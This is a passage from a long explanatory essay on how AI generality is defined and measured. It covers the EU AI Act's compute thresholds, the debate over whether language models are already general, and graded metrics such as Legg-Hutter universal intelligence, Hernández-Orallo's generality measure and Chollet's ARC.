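N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A language model with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which is small by 2026 standards, needs about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.96 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the line.

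Neither indicator measures how many tasks a model can do. Training compute is a reasonable clue for language models, since trillions of tokens of training text will almost certainly cover nearly every subject. It is a bad clue for other models, because a developer can use just as much compute to train a model for a single task. The guidelines therefore treat some large models as narrow, such as those that only transcribe speech, play games, forecast weather or increase the resolution of images. The compute threshold can also miss a small, efficient model that can do everything a larger one could a few years earlier.

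The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission had already changed its position on several points since a working paper earlier that year, and Orrick expects further revisions as the technology develops.

The Act changed on July 27, 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended law, lists 11 changes, none of which alters the definition of a general-purpose model. Companies that develop these models have the same duties as before. But the binary decision now has more serious consequences, because the EU's AI Office can investigate and fine these companies directly. Its periodic penalties can reach 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover for each day a breach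 continues.

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that present "systemic risk". According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model may fall into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP or if it meets other criteria in the Act. The European Commission describes the extra duties as assessing and reducing systemic risks, testing the model, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

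This adds a graded step to the binary split. Training compute is a rough sign of breadth at 10²³ FLOP, and of how powerful and potentially dangerous a model is at 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much. By the approximation above, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens falls just below the higher threshold.

The Act's systemic-risk category covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised biology model falls outside it if it counts as narrow, even if it designs dangerous viruses better than any chatbot. Other parts of the Act may still apply to products that contain the model. Anthropic's weapons thresholds, by contrast, would cover such a model if Anthropic made one.

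### A game player, a transcriber and a chatbot

The table applies the criteria to three systems that are harder to classify than Stockfish. The first two are hypothetical, and the third is the shop's chatbot.

| System | Purpose | Range | Learning | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model that plays 50 games | Narrow | Depends on the list of tasks | General only if it can learn other games by itself | Narrow |
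| A large model that transcribes speech in 90 languages | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow, although it meets both indicators |
| A customer-service chatbot built on a large language model | Narrow | Narrow in use, wide in ability | General, at least within a conversation | The model is general-purpose, but the finished chatbot probably isn't |

The game player's range depends on the list of tasks, just as a general system's level does. It can do 5 per cent of a list of 1,000 varied tasks that includes its 50 games, but half of a list of 100 games that includes the same 50.

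Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would probably classify it as narrow on either list. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they argue that a model trained on many tasks still has only narrow intelligence if it stays within the tasks its engineers had in mind. Testing the model on a 51st game would therefore be more informative than testing it on the first 50. If it could read the rules and play reasonably well, it would be general at least within games.

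Whether AlphaZero is narrow or general can depend on whether "the system" means the learning method or a trained program. DeepMind used the same method to train separate programs for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, each of which could play only its own game. People also had to supply the rules and start the training, so AlphaZero wouldn't pass Goertzel's test without help.

The transcriber shows why the Commission's indicators can't replace the definition. Suppose its developer trained it with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. The transcriber also produces text, so it would meet both indicators, but it can't summarise a recording or answer a question about it. Transcribing 90 languages hardly counts as 90 "distinct tasks" in the ordinary sense, because the system does the same thing in each.

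The decision would be harder if the developer had made the transcriber by further training a broad model, because the broad model's other abilities might remain. The transcriber's name and advertising wouldn't reveal them, so a regulator would have to test it on other tasks.

The customer-service chatbot has a similar problem, because its owner has restricted it with written instructions that don't remove any of the model's abilities. A customer might still talk it into writing a poem, for example. Morris and colleagues rate systems by what they can do, even if nobody uses them that way, so they would presumably classify the model as general.

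The EU AI Act handles this case well by separating models from finished systems. The language model is general-purpose however its developer sells it. Under Recital 100, a system built on such a model counts as general-purpose if the model lets it serve a variety of purposes. The shop's chatbot serves only one, so it probably doesn't count. This separation is practical because the developer knows how it trained the model, while the shop knows what its customers use the chatbot for.

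### The case for a binary split

Classifying a system as narrow or general takes much less human data than ranking it on a percentile scale. Comparing a system with 200 skilled people on each of 1,000 tasks would take 200,000 human attempts. To judge whether the system can do a wide range of tasks competently, an evaluator needs a standard for each task but doesn't have to know what share of professionals would meet it. For example, a contract summary is competent if it includes the important terms and gets them right, though experts may still disagree about borderline summaries.

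Laws also need yes-or-no answers. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that the guidelines aim to provide legal certainty, so that companies know when they have duties and what those duties are. A company can estimate its training compute before it starts training, but it can measure a model's percentile only once the model exists. Most of this certainty comes from the compute threshold, though, since the phrase "significant generality" by itself leaves plenty of room for argument.

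One reason for a binary split is that narrow and general systems may be different kinds of thing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare today's language models with ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by modern standards, but people could program it to do many kinds of calculation. An earlier machine, the Differential Analyzer, lacked this generality. Making it faster would not have made it programmable, so ranking the two machines by speed would have missed the main difference between them.

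For AI, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig see the equivalent difference in how a system gets its tasks. MYCIN, a 1970s program, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and SYSTRAN only translated. Their developers chose these tasks in advance, but a language model can take a task from its user's instructions, with or without examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters. Like a person, a language model can start looking for pairs after reading the definition, although its developers never planned for this task.

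Their article also contains a good argument against sudden jumps in ability. Some people believed that language models acquired arithmetic abruptly once they became large enough, because small models got every five-digit problem wrong and large ones got most of them right. A test that gave partial credit showed gradual improvement. To see why, suppose a model has to get five digits right, with the same independent chance p for each. Its chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵:

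| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The model's accuracy on single digits less than doubles from the first row to the last, but its score on whole problems rises about 25-fold. A yes-or-no test can therefore make gradual progress look like a leap, and a yes-or-no test of generality could do the same.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general intelligence, but they recommend a scorecard with several dimensions instead of a single yes or no. These views are compatible if the discontinuity is between systems that can accept new tasks from their users and systems that can't. That is close to a difference in kind, but systems that accept new tasks still differ by degree in how many they can do and how well.

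### Whether language models are already general

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the leading language models of 2023 were already general because they had five kinds of breadth. The models covered nearly every topic people write about online, did many different tasks, worked in dozens of languages, could handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, and could learn from instructions. The claim covered only information tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and whose results can be measured. This excluded folding laundry and much work whose quality is hard to score.

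They also admitted that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. A person who passes a law exam can usually do related work too, but a model that passes may not be able to, because developers often tune models to the kinds of question on the test. This makes it hard for anyone, including Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, to infer generality from exam results.

Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied that people have been making breathless predictions about AGI for decades. In the 1960s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought computer vision could be solved in a summer. This history is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show what the models of 2023 could do.

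Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a stronger case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, partly because they had much better models to discuss. They argued that general intelligence requires both breadth across several fields and strong performance within them. This answers the complaint by Morris and colleagues that breadth without performance isn't enough.

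They spend much of their argument rejecting requirements that they think people have added without good reason. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they don't require a general intelligence to be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain or exceed human abilities. No person knows everything, and people have false memories and biases, so making things up doesn't rule out general intelligence in a chatbot. A general intelligence also doesn't need to be able to move around. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

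They then look for evidence in three tiers:

- **Turing-test level.** The system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. In a separate study in 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level.** The system wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and shows competent creative and practical reasoning.
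- **Superhuman level.** The system makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, since very few people would pass it. Their yes-or-no conclusion therefore depends on where they chose to set the pass mark on a graded scale. Someone who required only conversation could have called language models general earlier, while someone who required breakthroughs would have waited longer.

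Chen's argument depends mainly on comparing large language models (LLMs) with individual people. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Majumdar and Yampolskiy disagree with Chen mainly about people. They deny that humans are general, so they could accept Chen's conclusion and still deny that LLMs are general.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the *Nature* comment depends on functionalism, a theory that identifies mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. This objection is relevant to whether a language model thinks, but much less relevant to sorting systems by their range of tasks, because a system could do a wide range of tasks without thinking.

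In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus makes the more practical objection that good test results, even across many tasks, are not enough to show general intelligence, because AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs. The article adds that few firms reported worthwhile returns from AI, and cites an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years.

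The evidence about jobs is directly relevant to generality, but the studies of job tasks that the article cites date from 2023, and the models have changed a lot since then. The economic evidence is weaker, because a firm may get little from a capable system if it hasn't reorganised its work, the law requires a human signature or the system costs too much. Chen and colleagues similarly treat profit as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of its definition.

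Goertzel considered the language models of 2023 narrow despite their huge scope. He prefers to call them "closed-scope" because the internet they learned from is limited to what people could already do. A century ago, nobody knew how to do many of those things. A language model trained on everything written by 1923 would have had to invent computer programming to match what people did next.

This is an excellent but very hard test of open-ended intelligence. It compares one model with a whole civilisation, because societies invent new kinds of task over generations and most people never invent one. By that standard, most individuals would have closed scopes too. Goertzel's description also fits current models less well than those of 2023, since newer ones have solved previously unsolved research problems. People still disagreed about whether language models are general when GPT-6 Astra came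 out in 2026.

### What two classes leave out

A binary split hides most differences in performance. The ChatGPT of 2023 and GPT-6 Astra are both general-purpose under the EU's definition, although the newer model is far more capable. Words such as "competently" and "satisfactory" set a minimum, and every system above it gets the same label. Knowing that two chatbots are both general would not help a hospital choose between them.

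The binary test has no class for systems of intermediate breadth. The model that does forty jobs in biology is much broader than AlphaFold and much narrower than a chatbot, but it has to be classed either as narrow, with Stockfish, or as general, with GPT-6 Astra.

Kriuk proposes two stages between narrow and general. "Automated" systems adjust their own settings using methods that people still have to configure, while "adaptive" systems need no such configuration. But Kriuk acknowledges that no system yet works without any human settings. The stages are based on how much a system depends on its designers, so they wouldn't necessarily help classify the biology model, which is intermediate in the range of tasks it can do. Other researchers have proposed grading generality itself.

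A bundle of narrow tools can also pass a test of range. An app might offer a menu of 1,000 specialised programs, including one that plays chess, one that translates French and one that reads chest scans. If each program is good at its job, the app handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. It therefore seems to be general AI under the ISO/IEC definition, even though none of its programs is more general than Stockfish.

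The EU's definition partly avoids this because it applies to models. A company can't create a general-purpose model by putting 1,000 narrow ones behind a menu, although the resulting app might serve as many purposes as a chatbot. The learning criterion excludes the app more directly, since the app can't do a 1,001st task until a programmer adds it.

Many chatbots also rely on separate tools, such as calculators and search engines, so the test shouldn't disqualify every system with specialised parts. Goertzel counts such tools as part of a language-model system as long as the language model does most of the coordinating. The menu, however, can't combine its programs for a job that nobody planned. With 1,000 tools, there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ways to feed the output of one into another. Most of these would be useless, but the developers can't have prepared for every useful one. An evaluator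 could therefore tell a bundle from a general system by setting jobs that need unfamiliar combinations, such as translating a French chess column and checking whether its recommended move loses.

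## Measuring generality by degree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the split between narrow and general because generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". They argue that people need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. Their scale runs from G.0 to G.5.

| Step | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
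| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games | Waymo's cars |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

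This scale can place some systems that the binary split handles badly. A model that plays 50 board games fits G.2, above AlphaGo and below a chatbot. The model that does 40 jobs in biology is harder to place, because it belongs at G.2 if biology is one domain, but at G.3 if reading images, planning experiments and writing up results count as different domains.

The same problem affects the examples in the table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put a Waymo car above AlphaGo because driving is a bundle of tasks, but one could also divide Go into judging positions, counting territory and planning captures. The question of whether to count an activity as one task or several arises at five boundaries on a six-step scale, compared with one in a binary split.

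G.3 also covers a very wide range, from a few domains to just short of a majority, so it includes both ChatGPT-3.5 and a later model that could control a web browser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish those two models by autonomy and other properties, not by generality. Deciding when a system moves up to G.4 would require a list of the domains of human thought, which they don't give.

The scale also depends partly on performance, since a system at G.1 has to "master" its task. Like Levels of AGI, it therefore has a gap at the bottom, with no place for a chess program that loses to beginners.

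### A class between narrow and general

Other researchers have kept the narrow and general classes and added one between them. In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) add a "broad" column to the table of Morris and colleagues for systems that do diverse and complex tasks in multiple domains. The systems they most want to include are "specialized generalists", which outperform 90 per cent of human experts in at least one area and at least match an unskilled person at nearly everything else. In 2024, they considered some medical systems built on language models to be close to this.

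They divide specialised generalists into three stages:

| Stage | Specialised skills | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | One domain | Unskilled person or slightly better |
| Competent | About 20% of typical tasks | At least the median skilled adult |
| Expert | About 90% of tasks | Between the 50th and 90th percentiles of skilled adults |

The percentages make these stages look more exact than G.3, but the 20 per cent comes from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes often produce four-fifths of the effects. Zhang and colleagues infer that a fifth of all skills would be enough for nearly 80 per cent of typical situations. This might be true of the most useful fifth, but a system could have a less useful fifth.

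The broad column's upper boundary is hard to find because Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the standard it reaches on most tasks. If "most" means 90 per cent, a system at the Expert stage of the broad column already counts as an Expert AGI.

The lower boundary has a different problem. A specialised generalist can do as wide a range of tasks as an ordinary chatbot and does one of them much better, so it isn't really intermediate in breadth. The biology model doesn't qualify because it can't write a letter, yet it is the kind of system that seems to need an intermediate category. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current AI is also hard to place on their broader timeline, somewhere between "artificial broad intelligence" and AGI.

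Kriuk defines the middle stage, "artificial adaptive intelligence", by how little people have to adjust a system for each new task. The definition comes with a formula, the adaptivity index:

α = (1 − h ÷ h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people have to choose for a task, h_max is the number for a rival system tuned by hand for that task, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the rival's. If the rival needs 50 settings, which Kriuk considers close to the minimum for a typical project, a system that needs 5 and performs 95 per cent as well has an index of 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

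Very different systems can have the same index. A system that fully matches its rival but takes a lot of work to set up, because it needs 25 settings, has an index of 0.5. So does a system that needs no settings but performs half as well as its rival.

A fully adaptive system needs no settings that change from task to task, so the boundary of the adaptive stage depends on how settings are counted. Kriuk counts the choice of a prompt template as one setting, but a prompt can contain a single instruction or thirty, and it isn't obvious that these should count equally.

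The index also depends on which tasks one includes. Kriuk gives the example of a program that needs no tuning for one family of equations but fails completely on another. A finished chess engine needs no new settings for each position, so its index for a collection of chess problems could be close to 1. The full definition would still exclude the engine if it didn't reconfigure itself for each task, but the index doesn't measure self-reconfiguration. Kriuk regards the dependence on tasks as a strength, because AI can then progress towards generality by adapting to wider sets of tasks. The index doesn't measure how wide a set is, so that requires a separate measure.

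### A score over every task a computer could set

One way to avoid arguments about which tasks to include is to include all of them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they then expressed as a formula.

An environment is anything that an agent, the system under test, can act in and that sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Most games, puzzles and exams can take this form. The agent's score is

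Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program can describe. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ, which can't exceed 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random row of digits almost certainly has no short program.

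Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some such rule is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count more towards its score.

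*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight them. Under this weighting, an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a million times less (2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000). Tax law surely takes a much longer program to describe than the coin game, so skill at tax law would add almost nothing to an agent's score, although far more people would pay for it.

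As a simple example of the score, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Reward in the simplest (1/2) | Reward in the second (1/4) | Reward in the most complex (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Specialist in the most complex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

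The specialist in the simplest environment outscores the generalist, even though it is useless in the other two. If the generalist earned 4/7 (about 0.57) in every environment, both would score 0.5, and nobody could tell them apart by score. The score combines performance and generality, so it can't replace the two separate ratings that Morris and colleagues give.

The full formula gives specialists much lower scores, because real specialists usually work in complex environments. Legg and Hutter compare the chess computer Deep Blue with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, takes the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The program would be hopeless at chess, but it could learn simple patterns in a huge number of environments, so it scores higher than Deep Blue. This ranking makes sense for a measure of general intelligence,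 but ranking the two by performance at chess would reverse it.

People might not score very well on this measure either. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, and they wonder whether some machine-learning algorithms would do about as well as people. They deliberately give no extra weight to the tasks people care about, so their measure could give a high rank to a system that few people would find useful.

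Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by generating random programs, treating each as an environment and testing the agent in it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) explain that the measure is computable only in the limit, so turning it into a practical test isn't straightforward.

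The score also depends on the programming language used to define K, since a program can be short in one language and long in another. If a different language swapped the complexities of the first two environments in the toy case, the first specialist's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the generalist's would stay at 0.4375, so the generalist would rank higher although neither agent had changed.

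Mathematicians have shown that switching languages changes program lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of only 10 bits changes a weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit they have no elegant solution.

Finally, a complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. It could follow elaborate rules but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity, so their measure works quite differently from one that begins with difficulty.

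### Separating capability from generality

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, replace the single score with two. They give an agent problems of many difficulties and plot its success against difficulty. If ψ(x) is the share of problems it solves at difficulty x, its capability is the area under the curve:

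Ψ = ∫ ψ(x) dx

Generality depends on where the successes are. A perfectly general agent solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it. To measure how far an agent is from this ideal, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate

M = ∫ x ψ(x) dx

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1 ÷ S

S is the spread, and Γ is generality. Success on a hard problem adds more to M than success on an easy one, so if two agents have the same capability, the one that fails easy problems and solves hard ones has a larger spread and is less general.

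A perfectly general agent has no spread, which makes Γ infinite. For comparisons between tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1. It is 0 when an agent does equally well at every difficulty. Here are four invented agents on a test with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
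| Solves everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Solves everything up to difficulty 4 | 4 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Solves 40% of problems at every difficulty | 4 | 4.9 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Solves only problems from 6 to 10 | 4 | 6.9 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the third agent, M is 0.4 × 10² ÷ 2 = 20, so the spread is √(40 − 16) ≈ 4.9. The last three agents are equally capable but differ as much as possible in generality. The first is as general as the second but only half as capable, like an assistant that can do any simple job but nothing difficult.

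This method doesn't require sorting problems into domains. An agent that ignores a whole domain fails even the easy problems in it, which lowers its generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that both average 62.5 per cent over six tasks. One gets some marks on every task but always fails problems of a certain kind. The other gets nothing on two tasks but solves the easy problems consistently. The second is more general once difficulty is taken into account, although the first looks more general because its marks are more even.

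High generality also makes an agent predictable. If a perfectly general agent can solve one problem, it can solve every easier one, so a buyer could test it on a few hard problems and safely infer how it would do on easier ones. The same inference would be badly wrong for the fourth agent in the table.

METR's time horizon comes from a similar curve, with difficulty measured by how long tasks take humans. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that for smooth curves, capability corresponds roughly to where success drops, and generality to how steeply it drops. The horizon reflects only where success drops, so two models with the same horizon can differ in generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do not themselves rely on slopes, because many real curves are too irregular.

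Researchers have applied the method to people, other animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer systems completed series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series of that kind but missed easier ones that followed another pattern. Even a small test of one kind of puzzle can therefore show that a system is narrow.

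People weren't perfectly general either. When 496 people attempted mazes, their average normalised generality was only 0.31. About 13 per cent scored below zero, which means they failed more often on easier mazes than on harder ones. In a benchmark that compared people with simple learning programs, the programs had similar capability and were more general.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found little sign that systems become less general as they become more capable. Of the 13 correlations they report between capability and normalised generality, 10 are positive. Nine are within 0.2 of zero, so we can usually infer little about one quantity from the other, which is a good reason to measure both. The highest, 0.92, came from an experiment in which people, macaques and neural networks recognised distorted pictures. The test had only a small range of difficulties, which may have produced the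 correlation.

The lowest correlation, −0.32, came from 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into species. When the researchers measured the difficulty of the same flowers in another way, the correlation became 0.11, and a different program was the most general. The method's main weakness is that its results depend on how one measures difficulty. Two reasonable measures that disagree about 150 flowers could disagree much more about all intellectual work. People find long multiplication harder than recognising a friend in a bad photograph, but a calculator can do only the multiplication. A system's generality could therefore depend on whether one ranks tasks by how hard they are for people or for computers.

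Generality in this sense also applies only to the tasks in the test. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed two world computer chess championships, using each opponent's strength as the measure of difficulty. The programs' average normalised generality was 0.73 in one championship and 0.41 in the other. A chess program can be fairly general among chess opponents because it mostly beats the weak ones and loses to the strong ones. The test would have to include easy tasks other than chess to show that the program is narrow in the ordinary sense. The method separates performance from generality, but people still have to choose which tasks to include.

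### How efficiently a system learns

All these measures can be applied to skills a system already has. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that such skills are poor evidence of intelligence because developers can build in knowledge of a task or provide unlimited practice, which improves the system at that task without making it any better at handling something new. Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably learn many other things.

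Testing more tasks doesn't solve this if the developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare the system for a thousand tasks much as they would for one. Chollet therefore wants tests to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Comparing systems requires accounting for what each knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new situations differed from that experience. Suppose two systems start with similar knowledge and learn an unfamiliar card game. One needs 10,000 practice games to play as well as a good amateur, and the other needs 50. If this pattern holds for other new tasks, the second system is more intelligent by this definition, even if the first has already mastered 50 other games and the second none.

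Chollet also separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. For AlphaZero, the training method is the learner and the finished game players are skill programs. When people write a chess program by hand, the intelligence involved is their own.

This leads to another way of grading generality, by how unfamiliar a situation can be before the system fails:

- **No generalisation.** A program plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game, so nothing can be new to it.
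- **Local generalisation.** A program trained on photographs of cats and dogs recognises the animals in new photographs.
- **Broad generalisation.** A household robot makes coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, and copes with problems its developers didn't foresee.
- **Extreme generalisation.** People handle entirely new kinds of task that have only abstract features in common with what they have done before.

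In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalisation. On his scale of generalisation, an app with a menu of 1,000 specialised programs can be less general than a robot that does only housework.

The scale covers only the range of human experience. Chollet doesn't consider success at every possible task a reasonable goal for AI, and would give no value to tasks irrelevant to people. Legg and Hutter took almost the opposite approach, wanting a measure that did not depend on any particular species or culture. Chollet's choice seems better for comparing AI with people, but it brings back the question of which tasks matter.

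Learning efficiency is also hard to measure in language models. A chatbot may learn a card game from a page of rules, but it has already read a vast amount of text, including descriptions of many other card games. It is a very inefficient learner if all of that text counts as experience, but a very efficient one if only the page of rules counts. Most of the text has nothing to do with cards, so a fair measure would presumably count only part of it, but nobody knows how much.

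Chollet's practical solution was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles whose successors include ARC-AGI-3. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only the basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to be born with. Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive built-in knowledge shouldn't be compared with people on such a test. Language models may well have such knowledge, since their training data can include discussions of similar puzzles.

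*Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) discusses Chollet's framework and how hard it is to measure the quantities in definitions like his. It proposes a "g-index" that a computer can calculate and that, like the Legg-Hutter score, is a single number.

Whether efficient learning matters more than existing skills depends on what one wants to know. Legg and Hutter raise this issue by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may learn faster while the adult can do more. Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when a system only has to do one fixed task. A hospital that wants to find lung nodules has little reason to care whether its program could learn other tasks. Learning matters more to an employer whose work changes every month, or to someone forecasting what AI will be able to do next.

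### Whether AGI needs an exact threshold

If intelligence comes in degrees, it may not be necessary to say exactly where AGI begins. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, takes this view. It describes a continuum of intelligence whose upper end is AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculations it requires.

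Genewein and colleagues use the measure, without calculating any scores, to explain why rough definitions of AGI and superintelligence are enough, provided the gap between them is large. By AGI they mean a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must also work perhaps ten times as fast. For 20,000 experts, that means surpassing 200,000 person-years of work in about one year.

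Without the date, the human group could use the latest AI, and in principle could even build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. The human standard would then rise as AI improved, so no system could clearly pass it.

A system that matched human experts at a broad range of tasks, without exceeding them, would surpass this definition of AGI but fall short of this definition of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues give it no separate level because their subject is how AI might get from one to the other. This is reasonable, since researchers can study a transition without drawing exact boundaries between its stages. A law that applies only from a certain stage does need an exact boundary, as voting laws need a minimum age.

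Rules and contracts about AI, such as the EU AI Act and Microsoft's old licences from OpenAI, need a threshold that both sides can check, preferably with the same result. Like a voting age of eighteen, the threshold doesn't have to mark a natural boundary.

Some of the most carefully reasoned definitions are the least useful by this standard, because a court could not apply them. It could not calculate a Legg-Hutter score, or recruit 20,000 experts, deny them everything invented since 2010 and wait ten years to find out whether a system was superintelligent.

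The two measures of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues are more practical, because a contract could specify the test problems and the scale of difficulty. It might require a capability of at least 6 and a normalised generality of at least 0.8. The capability threshold would exclude a system that could solve only easy problems, and the generality threshold would exclude a highly capable specialist that failed easy ones.

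Such a contract would also have to account for measurement error. Suppose a model's estimated capability is 6.2, with an interval from 5.8 to 6.6. A cautious safety rule might apply to any model that could plausibly have reached 6, while a customer who had promised a bonus for reaching 6 might refuse to pay until the whole interval was above 6. The model would have to follow the safety rule without earning the bonus. The two rules are consistent because a mistake has different consequences in each case.

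Using several thresholds makes each one less important. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest something like this for autonomy. Periodic reviews may be enough for a system that can do only one automated task, while a highly autonomous system may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Regulators could also add duties gradually as generality increases. Many of the boundaries would still be somewhat arbitrary, but a company whose model was placed one step too high would face a few unnecessary duties instead of all of them.

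## Combining uneven abilities into one rating

An AI system is jagged if it is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, full marks for mathematics, including calculus, but none for visual reasoning, which includes puzzles such as finding the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube. Plenty of people who have never learned calculus can solve that puzzle.

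People's abilities are uneven too, but someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, so one score gives a rough idea of how they would do on other tests. For an AI system, the same inference can be badly wrong. Anyone who wants to give an uneven system a single level has to decide how far its strengths should make up for its weaknesses.

### How the rule decides the level

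In this invented example, evaluators test a system on ten abilities and find that it is at the 99th, 99th, 98th, 95th, 92nd, 91st, 85th, 60th, 40th and 10th percentiles of the same group of people. The table applies five rules to these results, using the boundaries from Levels of AGI.

| Rule | Deciding figure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the percentiles | 76.9 | Competent |
| Median of the percentiles | 91.5 | Expert |
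| Lowest percentile | 10 | Emerging |
| Highest level reached on at least 80% of abilities | 60 (the eighth-highest) | Competent |
| Highest level reached on at least 90% of abilities | 40 (the ninth-highest) | Emerging |

The five rules give three different levels, although nobody disputes any of the test results.

The rules also reward different improvements. If the developer raised the 60 to 99, the mean would rise by nearly 4 points, but the lowest percentile would still be 10. Raising the 10 to 50 and the 40 to 50 would make the system Competent by the strictest rule but would not change the median.

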